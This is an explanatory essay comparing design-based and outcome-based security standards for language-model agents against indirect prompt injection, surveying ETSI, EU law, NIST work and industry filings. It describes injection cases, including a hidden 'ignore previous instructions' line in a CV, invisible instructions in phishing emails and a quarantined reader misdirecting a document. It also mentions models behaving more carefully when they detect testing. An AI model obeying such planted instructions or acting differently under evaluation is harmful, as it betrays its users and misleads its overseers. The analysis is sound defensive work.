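# Should security standards for language-model agents require particular designs or only demonstrated resistance to injected instructions?

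## Background: prompt injection and the ways to write a security rule

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending an email or running code. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, who can plant instructions in it that the agent then carries out. This is called prompt injection. Nobody has a reliable way to prevent it, so the bodies that write security standards for agents have to choose whether to require designs that limit what a compromised agent can do, or to leave the design to firms and require them to show that their agents resist injected instructions.

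### How an agent comes to obey a stranger

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA on the most capable systems, defines an agent as a generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. A standard can address either part. A firm can train the model to ignore suspicious instructions, or it can write the software so that some actions are unavailable whatever the model outputs.

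In a direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction. In an indirect injection, the user is honest, and the instruction is in content that the agent retrieves while doing the user's task. The source of that content has "no legitimate authority to direct the system" (*Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, 2026). Indirect injection is the main worry for agents, and "prompt injection" below refers to this kind unless otherwise specified. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it early on, both on their own applications and on real systems such as Microsoft's Bing Chat.

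*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter's system tells a model to assess whether a CV meets the requirements, then appends the CV. A candidate with no access to the system can hide a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

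This works because a model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the CV all go into that sequence, and the same layers of the network process them, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains. No part of the network treats some of the text as commands and the rest as material to work on. Developers can put markers, role labels or warnings around the untrusted part, but these are more text in the same sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. Developers can also train a model to respect the markers, but attackers have still got through, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026).

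The comparison with SQL injection in David C's title bears on what kind of rule could work. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form, for example, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command. Because this design removes the fault, a rule requiring it would have had nearly the same effect as a rule requiring resistance to SQL injection. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix so far, and David C thinks there may never be one. He advises firms to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

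Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not fully protect an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that false data can corrupt an agent's actions when the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, an agent told to pay this month's invoices might pay a forged one while following only its user's instructions.

Criminals have begun to write phishing emails that target both people and AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found such emails. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on October 22, 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, carried fake invoices for around $88,000 and posed as messages from the target company's own leaders. They also contained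 an instruction for email agents, written in white one-pixel text and encoded in characters that screens do not normally display. Both articles report attempts. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* emphasizes the difference between an injection being present and an attack succeeding, so a standard that requires "resistance" has to specify whether it counts injections or successful attacks.

### An email assistant and four ways to contain it

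An email assistant might be able to read its user's inbox, look up private records such as customer files, and send mail. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar assistant. The user has nothing to gain by attacking their own assistant, so the threat comes from outsiders, who can send the user whatever they like. An outsider might want to extract confidential information, have the assistant write to a colleague in the user's name, or make it delete a message the user should see.

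Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer the morning's enquiries. One enquiry is from an attacker and contains an instruction, in invisible text, to look up a customer's file and include it in the reply. The assistant reads the email, looks up the file and sends the reply. The user has permitted each of these actions, and the attacker only had to send an email. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. On this view, the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools.

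Four designs limit the damage by changing what surrounds the model.

In the quarantined-reader design, a model with no tools reads the emails, and a second, privileged model that can look up records and send mail never sees their text. This design is also called the dual-LLM pattern, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit it to the developer Simon Willison. In its stricter form, the privileged model handles the reader's findings only as a named placeholder, which ordinary software fills in when the email is sent.

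Under plan-then-execute, the assistant uses the user's request to set its list of actions before it opens any email. An email cannot add a step, but it can still affect the wording of a reply already on the list.

Data labels record where a value came from and who may receive it, and software checks them before each action. A label on the customer's file would stop it from going to an outside address.

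A runtime monitor is ordinary software, outside the model, that allows or refuses each tool call. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division and the training organisation SANS recommend essentially this design. They regard instructions in a prompt as suggestions and denial by default as the real control.

All four make an agent less flexible, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge. Their patterns deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. They contrast these patterns with defences that rely on a model's judgment, such as training the agent's model to reject injections or having a second model screen the input. Those defences make attacks harder but guarantee nothing. Asking the user to confirm each action is another option, but tired people approve unsafe actions, and even a vigilant user may miss data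 hidden in non-printing characters.

### Three kinds of rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's activity they target. A rule can govern what the firm does, what results, or how the firm plans. The table gives an invented clause of each kind for the email assistant.

| Kind of rule | What it fixes | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The design or measure | A quarantined reader shall process every incoming email, and the model that can send mail shall never receive an email's text. |
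| Outcome-based | The result | In tests with adaptive attacks, fewer than 1 injection attempt in 1,000 shall cause the assistant to disclose a private record. |
| Management-based | The process | The provider shall list every route by which untrusted content reaches the assistant, document a safeguard for each, and review the list after every incident. |

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. An adaptive attack is one the tester designed against the particular defence under test. Without the word "adaptive", the second clause would be much weaker, since a firm could pass by blocking a list of known attacks. In the third clause, untrusted content means anything an attacker could have written, including emails, web pages and tool results.

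Some writers call prescriptive rules "design standards" or "means-based" rules, and call outcome-based rules "performance-based". The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter from a 2018 US study of safety rules in dangerous industries, warns that some professionals say "performance-based" when they mean management-based. It adds that a management-based rule is also prescriptive in a sense, because it specifies how firms must manage themselves.

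Coglianese and Lazer find management-based rules effective where firms differ a great deal from one another and regulators have trouble measuring results. In their first example, food safety, US rules require each meat or poultry firm to work out where contamination could enter its process, set its own limits at those points and keep records. Agents vary too, and a large part of the dispute is about whether anyone can measure their resistance to injected instructions well.

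An outcome-based rule can require a test before release, which is what "demonstrated resistance" means in a standard. It can instead impose a general duty or liability, under which nobody examines the assistant beforehand but the provider pays if a customer's file leaks. The National Academies doubt that liability is enough on its own, partly because firms may believe the accident will never happen to them.

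The boundaries between the kinds of rule are also blurry. "Separate untrusted content from privileged actions" is vaguer than "use a quarantined reader", and a firm could meet it in several ways. It might use a quarantined reader, or it might have a runtime monitor apply a rule of thumb that David C takes from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger was entitled to do.

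Yet the vaguer clause still concerns design. If a firm trained its model so well that no tester ever got an injected instruction past it, then gave that model the inbox, the customer files and the ability to send, with nothing in between, the firm would pass the outcome-based clause and fail the separation clause. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is harder to classify. They write that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be "impossible" for that input to trigger any consequential action. The principle is phrased as a result, but no number of failed attacks can establish that something is impossible. Only the structure of the system could, so in practice the principle is a requirement about design.

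Clauses that combine means and ends are also common. The National Academies cite a rule that requires protective equipment (a means) that has passed tests for fire and impact resistance (an end). A standard for agents could likewise require a runtime monitor and set a maximum attack success rate for the system that contains it.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Most standards are voluntary at first. Drafters write "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, but even a "shall" binds only those who have some reason to conform. A law may cite the standard and make it compulsory. A government department may buy only from suppliers who meet it. A bank may write it into its contract with the firm that supplies its email assistant, so that departing from the standard breaches the contract even if no law requires compliance.

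Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which recognised European bodies write at the European Commission's request. The EU's AI Act follows this model. Its requirements for high-risk systems are deliberately abstract, and standards are supposed to make them more prescriptive, according to *Making digital regulation work* (2025). Under the Act's *Article 40*, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, so far as the standard covers them, once the Union's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. Cybersecurity is one of the ten areas for which the Commission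 has requested standards.

If a harmonised standard named the quarantined reader, a firm could lawfully use a different design, but it would lose the presumption that it complies with the Act and would have to prove compliance with other evidence. The harder that proof is, the stronger the firm's incentive to use the named design, and for prompt injection the proof is difficult. A law that made the same clause compulsory would put even more pressure on firms to use the design, unless it had an equivalence route, a provision that lets a firm depart from a named design if it proves an equally good result.

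The best argument for requiring particular designs is that tests cannot cover every attack. There are endless ways to rephrase an injection, as David C points out, and a test can only sample the ones its testers thought of. An inspector who confirms that the sending model never receives the text of an email does not have to predict what future emails will contain. Regulators also know how to inspect designs, and the National Academies list ease of checking among the chief advantages of prescriptive rules.

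The best argument for requiring outcomes is that customers want their files kept private, and a firm can install a quarantined reader and still leak them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that if the reader has access to sensitive data when it drafts a reply, a malicious email can get it to encode that data in the draft. The National Academies make the same point about offshore platforms, where a limit on the oil in a discharge addresses the harm more directly than an order to fit a particular separator. An outcome-based rule also lets a firm adopt a better design as soon as one is invented, which matters a good deal in a field where the dual-LLM pattern dates only from 2023.

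## What current AI security standards and guidance require

The main European and American texts mostly require firms to run a process. They also impose a broad duty to withstand attacks, but do not settle how a firm should prove it has met that duty. They do not require a quarantined reader, plan-then-execute, data labels or a runtime monitor. Official advice puts more emphasis on design, as do many of the comments NIST received in 2026 when it asked how to secure agents.

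### ETSI's baseline standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is the most detailed of these texts. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on December 8, 2025, and gave national bodies until September 30, 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Most of its duties fall on developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and on system operators, who deploy it. Clause 5 lists all the requirements as numbered provisions under 13 principles.

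The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Clause 5 doesn't mention it, but several provisions still apply because ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs", and an email with a hidden instruction fits that definition. The table sorts the provisions that matter most for injection.

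| Provision | Verb | What the firm has to do | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | shall | Design and implement the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | Outcome-based, with no pass mark |
| 5.1.2-6 | shall | Grant only those permissions on other systems that the AI system needs to function, and assess their risk | Prescriptive, in general terms |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | shall | Apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs | Prescriptive, in general terms |
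| 5.1.3-1 | shall | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Management-based |
| 5.1.3-2 | shall | Pass on word of threats that the developer cannot resolve, first to operators and then to users | Management-based |
| 5.1.4-1 | should | Build in the means for human oversight | Prescriptive, in general terms |
| 5.2.5-1 and 5.2.5-2 | shall | Test before release, and again before deployment | Management-based |
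| 5.2.5-2.1 | should | Use independent security testers | Management-based |
| 5.4.2-1 | shall | Log system and user actions | Management-based |
| 5.4.2-2 | should | Analyse the logs for anomalies and breaches | Management-based |

ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 comes closest to requiring resistance to injection, but it sets no attack success rate or minimum number of attempts and does not describe the attacker. If testers got 1 injection in 100 past an email assistant, its provider could not tell from the provision whether the assistant had passed. ETSI also accepts, in provision 5.1.3-4, that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a firm applies. The word "withstand" in provision 5.1.2-2 can therefore hardly mean that no attack succeeds, but clause 5 does not define it.

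The permissions provision, 5.1.2-6, comes closest to a design requirement, and it would help with many agents. An agent that only summarises mail, for example, would lose the ability to send it. But the email assistant has to read mail, look up records and send replies, so it needs all three permissions. Its provider could fully comply, and a hidden instruction could still make the assistant include a customer's file in a reply. To prevent that, the provision would have to make the assistant's permissions depend on what it had just read, as the rule of thumb from Willison and Bista does.

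Sanitisation is an even weaker measure. ETSI defines it as cleaning and validating data or inputs, partly to remove malicious content. It can remove that content only if software recognises it, and David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases.

Clause 5 requires separation in one provision, which covers development and model tuning but not the running agent. Provision 5.2.2-3 requires developers to do this work in dedicated environments, with technical controls to ensure separation and least privilege. ETSI mainly wants to stop training data from spreading.

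The rest is largely management-based and leaves much to the firm's discretion. Operators have to apply controls to the risks they find, but they may take into account cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance" (5.1.3-1.3). Threat modelling "should" address attacks specific to AI, and the three examples are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, which all attack training data or try to extract it. The testing provisions do not specify what testers should try. One of them, 5.2.5-4.1, recommends checking that a model's outputs do not give operators or end-users unintended influence over the system. This resembles a test for injection, but it does not mention outsiders, such as a stranger who emails the assistant.

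### What the companion documents add

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) covers an earlier version of the standard with nearly the same provisions. It illustrates them with four examples: a chatbot, a fraud detector, a large provider of language models, and a small organisation with an open model. None is an agent like the email assistant, although the chatbot may control other services, such as a booking system.

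The guide recommends that the firm meet the duty to withstand attacks through threat modelling, with a test case for each control it adopts. Its specific recommendation to the chatbot's developers against prompt injection is input validation, which it repeats in its passages on training and configuration changes. This advice emphasizes keeping malicious text away from the model.

The guide is better on permissions, where it discusses "agentic systems" directly and warns that their actions "are not fully predictable, and can be coerced by an attacker". It tells firms to consider every possible state of the model, including unintended ones, and to ask what would happen if someone used the integrations in the wrong order or for the wrong purpose. It also suggests listing all the integrations with their permissions and asking a security specialist how they could use them to cause harm. A specialist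 who did this for the email assistant would almost immediately find the route from inbox to customer file to outgoing mail, but the guide leaves the firm to decide what to do about it.

The guide cannot be used to determine whether a firm complies, because ETSI left verification to another document, TS 104 216. That document was still in development in January 2026, according to a notice on WiredGov, a site that republishes UK government announcements. ETSI had already separated requirements from assessment for internet-connected consumer devices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'*, the standard for those devices focuses on outcomes and lets manufacturers choose their security measures, while a separate specification sets out how to assess a product against it.

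The effect of provision 5.1.2-2, the duty to withstand attacks, depends on how assessors must check it under TS 104 216. If they have to run adaptive attacks and apply a pass mark, the provision becomes an outcome-based rule. If they only have to confirm that a threat model and a test report are on file, it becomes a management-based rule, regardless of its wording.

### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

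Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, which include tools that screen CVs for recruiters but usually not ordinary email assistants. It requires these systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This covers injection, such as when a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV.

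The article lists attacks that a provider's technical measures must address where appropriate: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It does not name injection. Providers must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the listed attacks, using means of their choice that suit the circumstances and the risks. The rule is outcome-based, with a proportionality test instead of a threshold. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has tried to make it more concrete in a cybersecurity guideline with a section on resistance to "alterations of use" and a list of applicable measures.

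An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the harmonised standards were late.

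ETSI's EN 304 223 does not fill that gap. The Commission asked two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the cybersecurity standard to accompany Article 15. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for the ETSI standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. A recruiter's supplier could follow every provision and still lack the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard brings. The text from CEN and CENELEC therefore matters more than ETSI's for the question of whether to require particular designs or only demonstrated resistance.

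The EU's Cyber Resilience Act reaches more agents, because it covers software products in general. Most of its duties start on December 11, 2027. Under the essential requirements in Annex I, manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, which is a management-based duty, and then meet the listed requirements that apply to their product. Some of these specify outcomes, such as protecting the confidentiality of data. Others concern design in general terms, such as limiting a product's attack surfaces and reducing the impact of incidents with suitable mitigation techniques.

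The requirement to reduce impact is the closest EU law comes to making firms contain a compromised agent. A runtime monitor would help meet it, but so would many cheaper measures, because the Act does not specify how much a firm must reduce the impact.

Another item on the list, which could be far stricter, requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators are unlikely to read this literally, since language models are known to follow injected instructions and a literal reading would bar the sale of any agent that can read and send email. The list also applies only on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. But if "vulnerability" refers to the whole product and not to the model inside it, the requirement would push manufacturers towards containment, because they can close the route from a stranger's email to a customer's file even though they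 cannot fix the model.

A high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection Article 15 requires.

### NIST's unfinished overlays and its new taxonomy

US federal agencies choose security controls for their information systems from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. An overlay selects and adapts these controls for one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) is a project to write overlays for AI. NIST renamed it in October 2026 to comply with an executive order that requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

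NIST plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. These two are the texts most likely to bind AI agents used by the US government, but NIST has not posted a draft of either. When NIST updated the project's page on October 20, 2026, the only overlay text there was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast.

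It could turn out to be much more prescriptive than ETSI's standard, because SP 800-53 already contains controls that resemble two of the four designs. One has software enforce rules about where information may flow, sometimes using labels attached to the data. Another calls for a reference monitor, a small, tamper-proof component that checks every request for access. Security engineers wrote these controls for conventional software, but an overlay could apply them to agents.

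NIST's other relevant text is a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), also called SP 2400-102, a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations released on November 9, 2026 and open for comment until December 18. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and the corresponding mitigations, and points to a new index of such attacks. The taxonomy imposes no requirements. It is meant to give the writers of other standards a common vocabulary, and a design that it lists as a recognised mitigation is easier to cite in a later rule. The previous edition, from March 2025, already advised designers to assume that injections are possible wherever a model reads untrusted input. As examples, it suggested using several models with different permissions, which is the idea behind the quarantined reader, and using well-defined interfaces to untrusted data.

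### Advice that favours containment

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has taken the clearest position of any government body. In its December 2025 post, David C says prompt injection may never be completely fixed, so he advises designers to concentrate more on deterministic safeguards (ones that do not depend on a language model) than on keeping malicious content away from the model. He refers readers to two research papers on secure designs, one by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues. Under the heading "Make it harder", he also recommends marking untrusted text and similar techniques. He wants firms to log failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries, and he warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" injection.

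David C presents these steps as aligned with the earlier version of ETSI's standard. ETSI's own guide to the same provisions gives input validation as its example of a defence against injection. A firm can follow either reading, and the resulting email assistants would be very different. Following ETSI's guide, the firm would add a filter to the inbox, whereas following David C, it would remove the model's ability to send mail while the model is handling a stranger's text. A firm that wants to spend as little as possible will choose the filter, and EN 304 223 gives an assessor little basis for objecting.

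He argues for acting early by pointing to SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. He fears the same will happen as firms build language models into most applications. The comparison supports acting early more than it supports any particular design, because SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, had a complete fix that defaults could adopt.

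OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* in December 2025. The first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goals, which includes injection. The list suggests mitigations, but nobody certifies products against it. Its most useful idea for standards writers is "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. This goes further than ETSI's permissions provision, because an assistant that needs permission to send mail may not need to decide by itself when to send it and to whom.

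Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has also published voluntary guidance on agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework is mostly management-based. It advises firms to assess risks beforehand, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and inform users. It also addresses design by advising firms to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start.

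### What firms and advocates asked NIST to do

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a request for information on agent security on January 8, 2026. The Federal Register notice (2026) asked for concrete examples and recommendations by March 9, and NIST (2026) said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, counted more than 930 submissions.

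Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarise over 80 responses that they consider substantive. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Respondents largely agreed that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that defences inside the model are not enough, but they disagreed about what NIST should do about it.

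Trade associations asked for flexibility. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by TechNet, a lobby group of technology executives, calls for guidelines that define performance rather than prescribe architectures. TechNet warns that premature mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which are best. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), wants the government to define the required safety outcomes and let industry decide how to build agents. Both cite aviation, where US regulators have moved from uniform requirements towards rules based on risk and performance.

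An outcome-based rule needs a way to measure outcomes, and both associations concede that there is no good one. TechNet calls evaluation "one of the most important and underdeveloped areas in agent security", and CCIA writes that "current evaluation methods for agents are in their infancy". TechNet would like developers to show measured robustness against prompt injection, among other things, but it proposes no figure or test. The lack of good evaluations weakens the case for relying on outcomes now, though not necessarily later. Some respondents offered figures for reliability, a related property. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents to be reliable 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time, and that today's agents fall short.

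TechNet's letter also supports design measures more than its headline request suggests. It recommends least-privilege access to tools, sandboxing, runtime monitoring and "strong separation between high-trust and low-trust actions". Its examples of outcomes also include least privilege, which is a property of how a firm builds a system. The association's engineering views are therefore close to those of people who want architectural rules, but it objects to NIST mandating particular architectures. Its members would bear the cost of complying with such a mandate.

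Perplexity, which sells a browser operated by an agent, made the most technical case for controls outside the model. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a lightly adapted version of the company's submission, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a stack of defences: filters on inputs, training of the model, sandboxed execution, and finally deterministic enforcement of policy for high-consequence actions. They reason that each generation of computing has struggled to keep code separate from data, and that agents may have the worst version of the problem. They write that Perplexity's own research on injection in web pages strengthens the case for "strict separation between web content and action policies", meaning that a web page should not influence the rules that decide what the agent may do.

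Limiting the requirement to high-consequence actions would make it easier to comply with, but someone has to decide which actions those are. Sending a customer's file to an outside address clearly qualifies, while deleting an email may or may not. Li and colleagues also point out that any rule based on permissions is harder to apply to agents than to conventional software. Conventional software follows steps that its developers wrote in advance, but an agent works out its own steps from a general goal, so its developer often cannot list beforehand exactly which permissions it will need. They conclude that security engineers have to adapt least privilege for agents.

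According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, and the security vendors Elastic and CrowdStrike, like Perplexity, argued for at least one layer of deterministic enforcement outside the model. This was among the most frequent concrete requests in the filings. Some of those who asked for it sell security products, which is a reason to treat their support with caution, but AI developers who would have to build the layer into their own agents also asked for it.

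Two non-profits came closer to asking for required designs. One is the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI. In its *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) argues that the most reliable constraints on an agent are architectural. He lists network segmentation that lets the agent reach only authorised addresses, a separate sandbox for each tool, permissions that expire by default, and human approval for irreversible or outward-facing actions. He wants NIST or its partners to draft a standard for each. With the human approval requirement, the email assistant could not send a reply without its user's consent, which would stop most leaks, at least while the user was paying attention.

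Mallah mainly argues that the first line of defence should be a deterministic control outside the model, because an attacker may be able to fool both a model and the model supervising it. Such a control, he writes, "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". He is right about deception, but people can still write the wrong rules for the control. Some frontier models can recognise when they are being evaluated, and he considers any test result invalid if the evaluators have not controlled for this. A model that was more careful under test than in use would pass an outcome-based rule without deserving to. Mallah still wants extensive testing alongside the architectural standards.

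The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, made the strongest call for mandatory requirements. Its *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes that NIST set minimum engineering requirements for what actions an agent may take, how it calls tools, how firms control changes to it and how they contain it. Federal procurement rules would then make compliance mandatory and turn OWASP's principle of least agency into a formal purchasing standard. FDD also wants security tests before a federal agency first authorises an agent and after any significant change to it. It asks NIST for interim guidance because agencies already use agents while the COSIS agent overlays are unfinished.

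FDD argues that most failures of agents are "authority failures", in which someone allowed the agent to do something it should never have been able to do. It therefore recommends that designers start with the outcomes they cannot accept, trace the paths that lead to them and remove those paths. For the email assistant, this means blocking the path by which a customer's file could reach a stranger. FDD acknowledges that this works only for outcomes that someone has thought of in advance, and recommends monitoring and human oversight for the rest. Its minimum requirements do not specify a quarantined reader or any of the other three designs, so a firm would still have some choice in how to meet them.

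The filings also show how easily a requirement can become too specific. Cognition, which makes coding agents, urged the use of virtual machines to isolate agents, because containers, a lighter form of isolation, share the core of the host's operating system. Although this may be good engineering advice, a standard that required it would rule out every product built on containers, including those secured in some other way. Wallsten and Oh Lam observe that standards which codify one architecture favour the firms whose products already match it, and that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Only one filer, the App Association, raised this directly. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that any single company could capture the process at present, since the respondents work at so many different layers of the technology. They worry instead that once NIST chooses a design, every other firm will have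 to build to it.

Keeping NIST's guidance voluntary would not help much either, in their view. Courts are likely to treat a published NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and insurers are likely to copy it into their own requirements. Even if the trade associations get the voluntary guidance they asked for, their members could still be bound by whatever designs it describes.

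## Formal proofs: what the named designs guarantee

If a standard could bind firms to the designs it describes, its drafters need to know what those designs guarantee. Plan-then-execute and the quarantined reader both stop an injection from adding actions to a task, but the injection can still change the contents of the actions the user asked for. Data labels prevent much of this. Proofs published in 2026 show where leaks remain, and many come from details that a clause naming the design would leave out.

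### Plan-then-execute

The email assistant's list of actions for the morning's enquiries might be to open each one, look up the relevant record, draft an answer and send it. Suppose again that one enquiry contains a hidden instruction to include another customer's file in the reply.

Plan-then-execute alone does not stop the attack in the example. The attacker's email cannot make the assistant delete messages or write to a colleague, because neither action is on the list. But it can influence the looking up, drafting and sending, which are on the list. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that injected text can still affect the recipients and body of a planned message. An attacker who is due a reply anyway can have the assistant search for more sensitive information and hide it in that reply.

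A very short list of permitted actions can still be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits in advance to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The name also covers very different systems. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a family of designs that differ in how much the executor, the component that carries out the plan, decides for itself. The executor can be a simple loop that calls predefined functions, or it can pass each step to a second agent that reads tool results and picks its own next call. If a step were "deal with this enquiry", that second agent would read the attacker's email with access to every tool the step allowed, and an injection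 in the email could control which of them it used. The paper recommends giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs. Some versions also write a new plan when a step fails, which exposes the planner to untrusted text if it reads the failed step's output.

### The quarantined reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, showed step by step how his quarantined reader would summarise an email. Ordinary software called the controller runs the tools and stores the results. Answering an enquiry would go like this:

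1. The privileged model asks for the newest enquiry. The controller fetches it and stores it as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks the reader to draft an answer to VAR1. The controller fills in the text, runs the reader and stores the draft as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to send VAR2, and the controller fills in the draft and sends it.

The hidden instruction reaches only the reader, so it cannot trigger a new lookup or message. Willison allows one exception to the rule against passing on the reader's output. If the reader must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the choice is in the set and pass it to the privileged model.

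The injection still controls what the reader writes, which is how a customer's record can leak through a draft. The reader can also return a false value. Willison (2025) discusses an example by Google DeepMind researchers in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to fetch the document and send it, and uses the reader to extract the address. An injection in the notes makes the reader return the attacker's address, so the document is sent to the attacker.

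Willison's 2023 post proposing the design calls it "pretty bad", partly because any later feature that mistakenly passed untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The model that reads untrusted text could also write a message that persuades the user to copy encoded private data into the attacker's website.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a narrower version that limits the reader to a strict format. An agent that collects invoices gives each file to a separate reader, which may answer only yes or no. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by supplying an actual invoice. The restriction works because the task needs so little from the reader, whereas an assistant that has to write a personal answer to each enquiry needs much more.

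### CaMeL: a fixed program plus data labels

Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to prevent errors like the misdirected document. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calling the quarantined reader when it needs to extract something from untrusted text. The interpreter also attaches data labels to every value, and policies check these labels before each tool call. The policies are ordinary Python functions, as *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains.

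In Bob's case, the address is untrusted because it comes from untrusted notes. If the policy allows mail only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops and asks the user. In the running example, a draft that uses another customer's file carries the same limits on who may read it. The attacker isn't allowed to read the file, so the interpreter refuses to send the draft, and the file stays private even though the reader model obeyed the hidden instruction.

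An injection can still change the wording of any message that the policies allow. It could, for instance, insert a request to approve a payment into an email to the user's colleague, if the policies let text from strangers into internal mail. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL completes 77 percent of tasks on one benchmark, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

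The protection also depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that labelling schemes generally treat whatever the user types as trusted, so a stranger's text is wrongly labelled as trusted when a user pastes it in. FIDES, another labelling system, treats any value that someone forgot to label as trusted.

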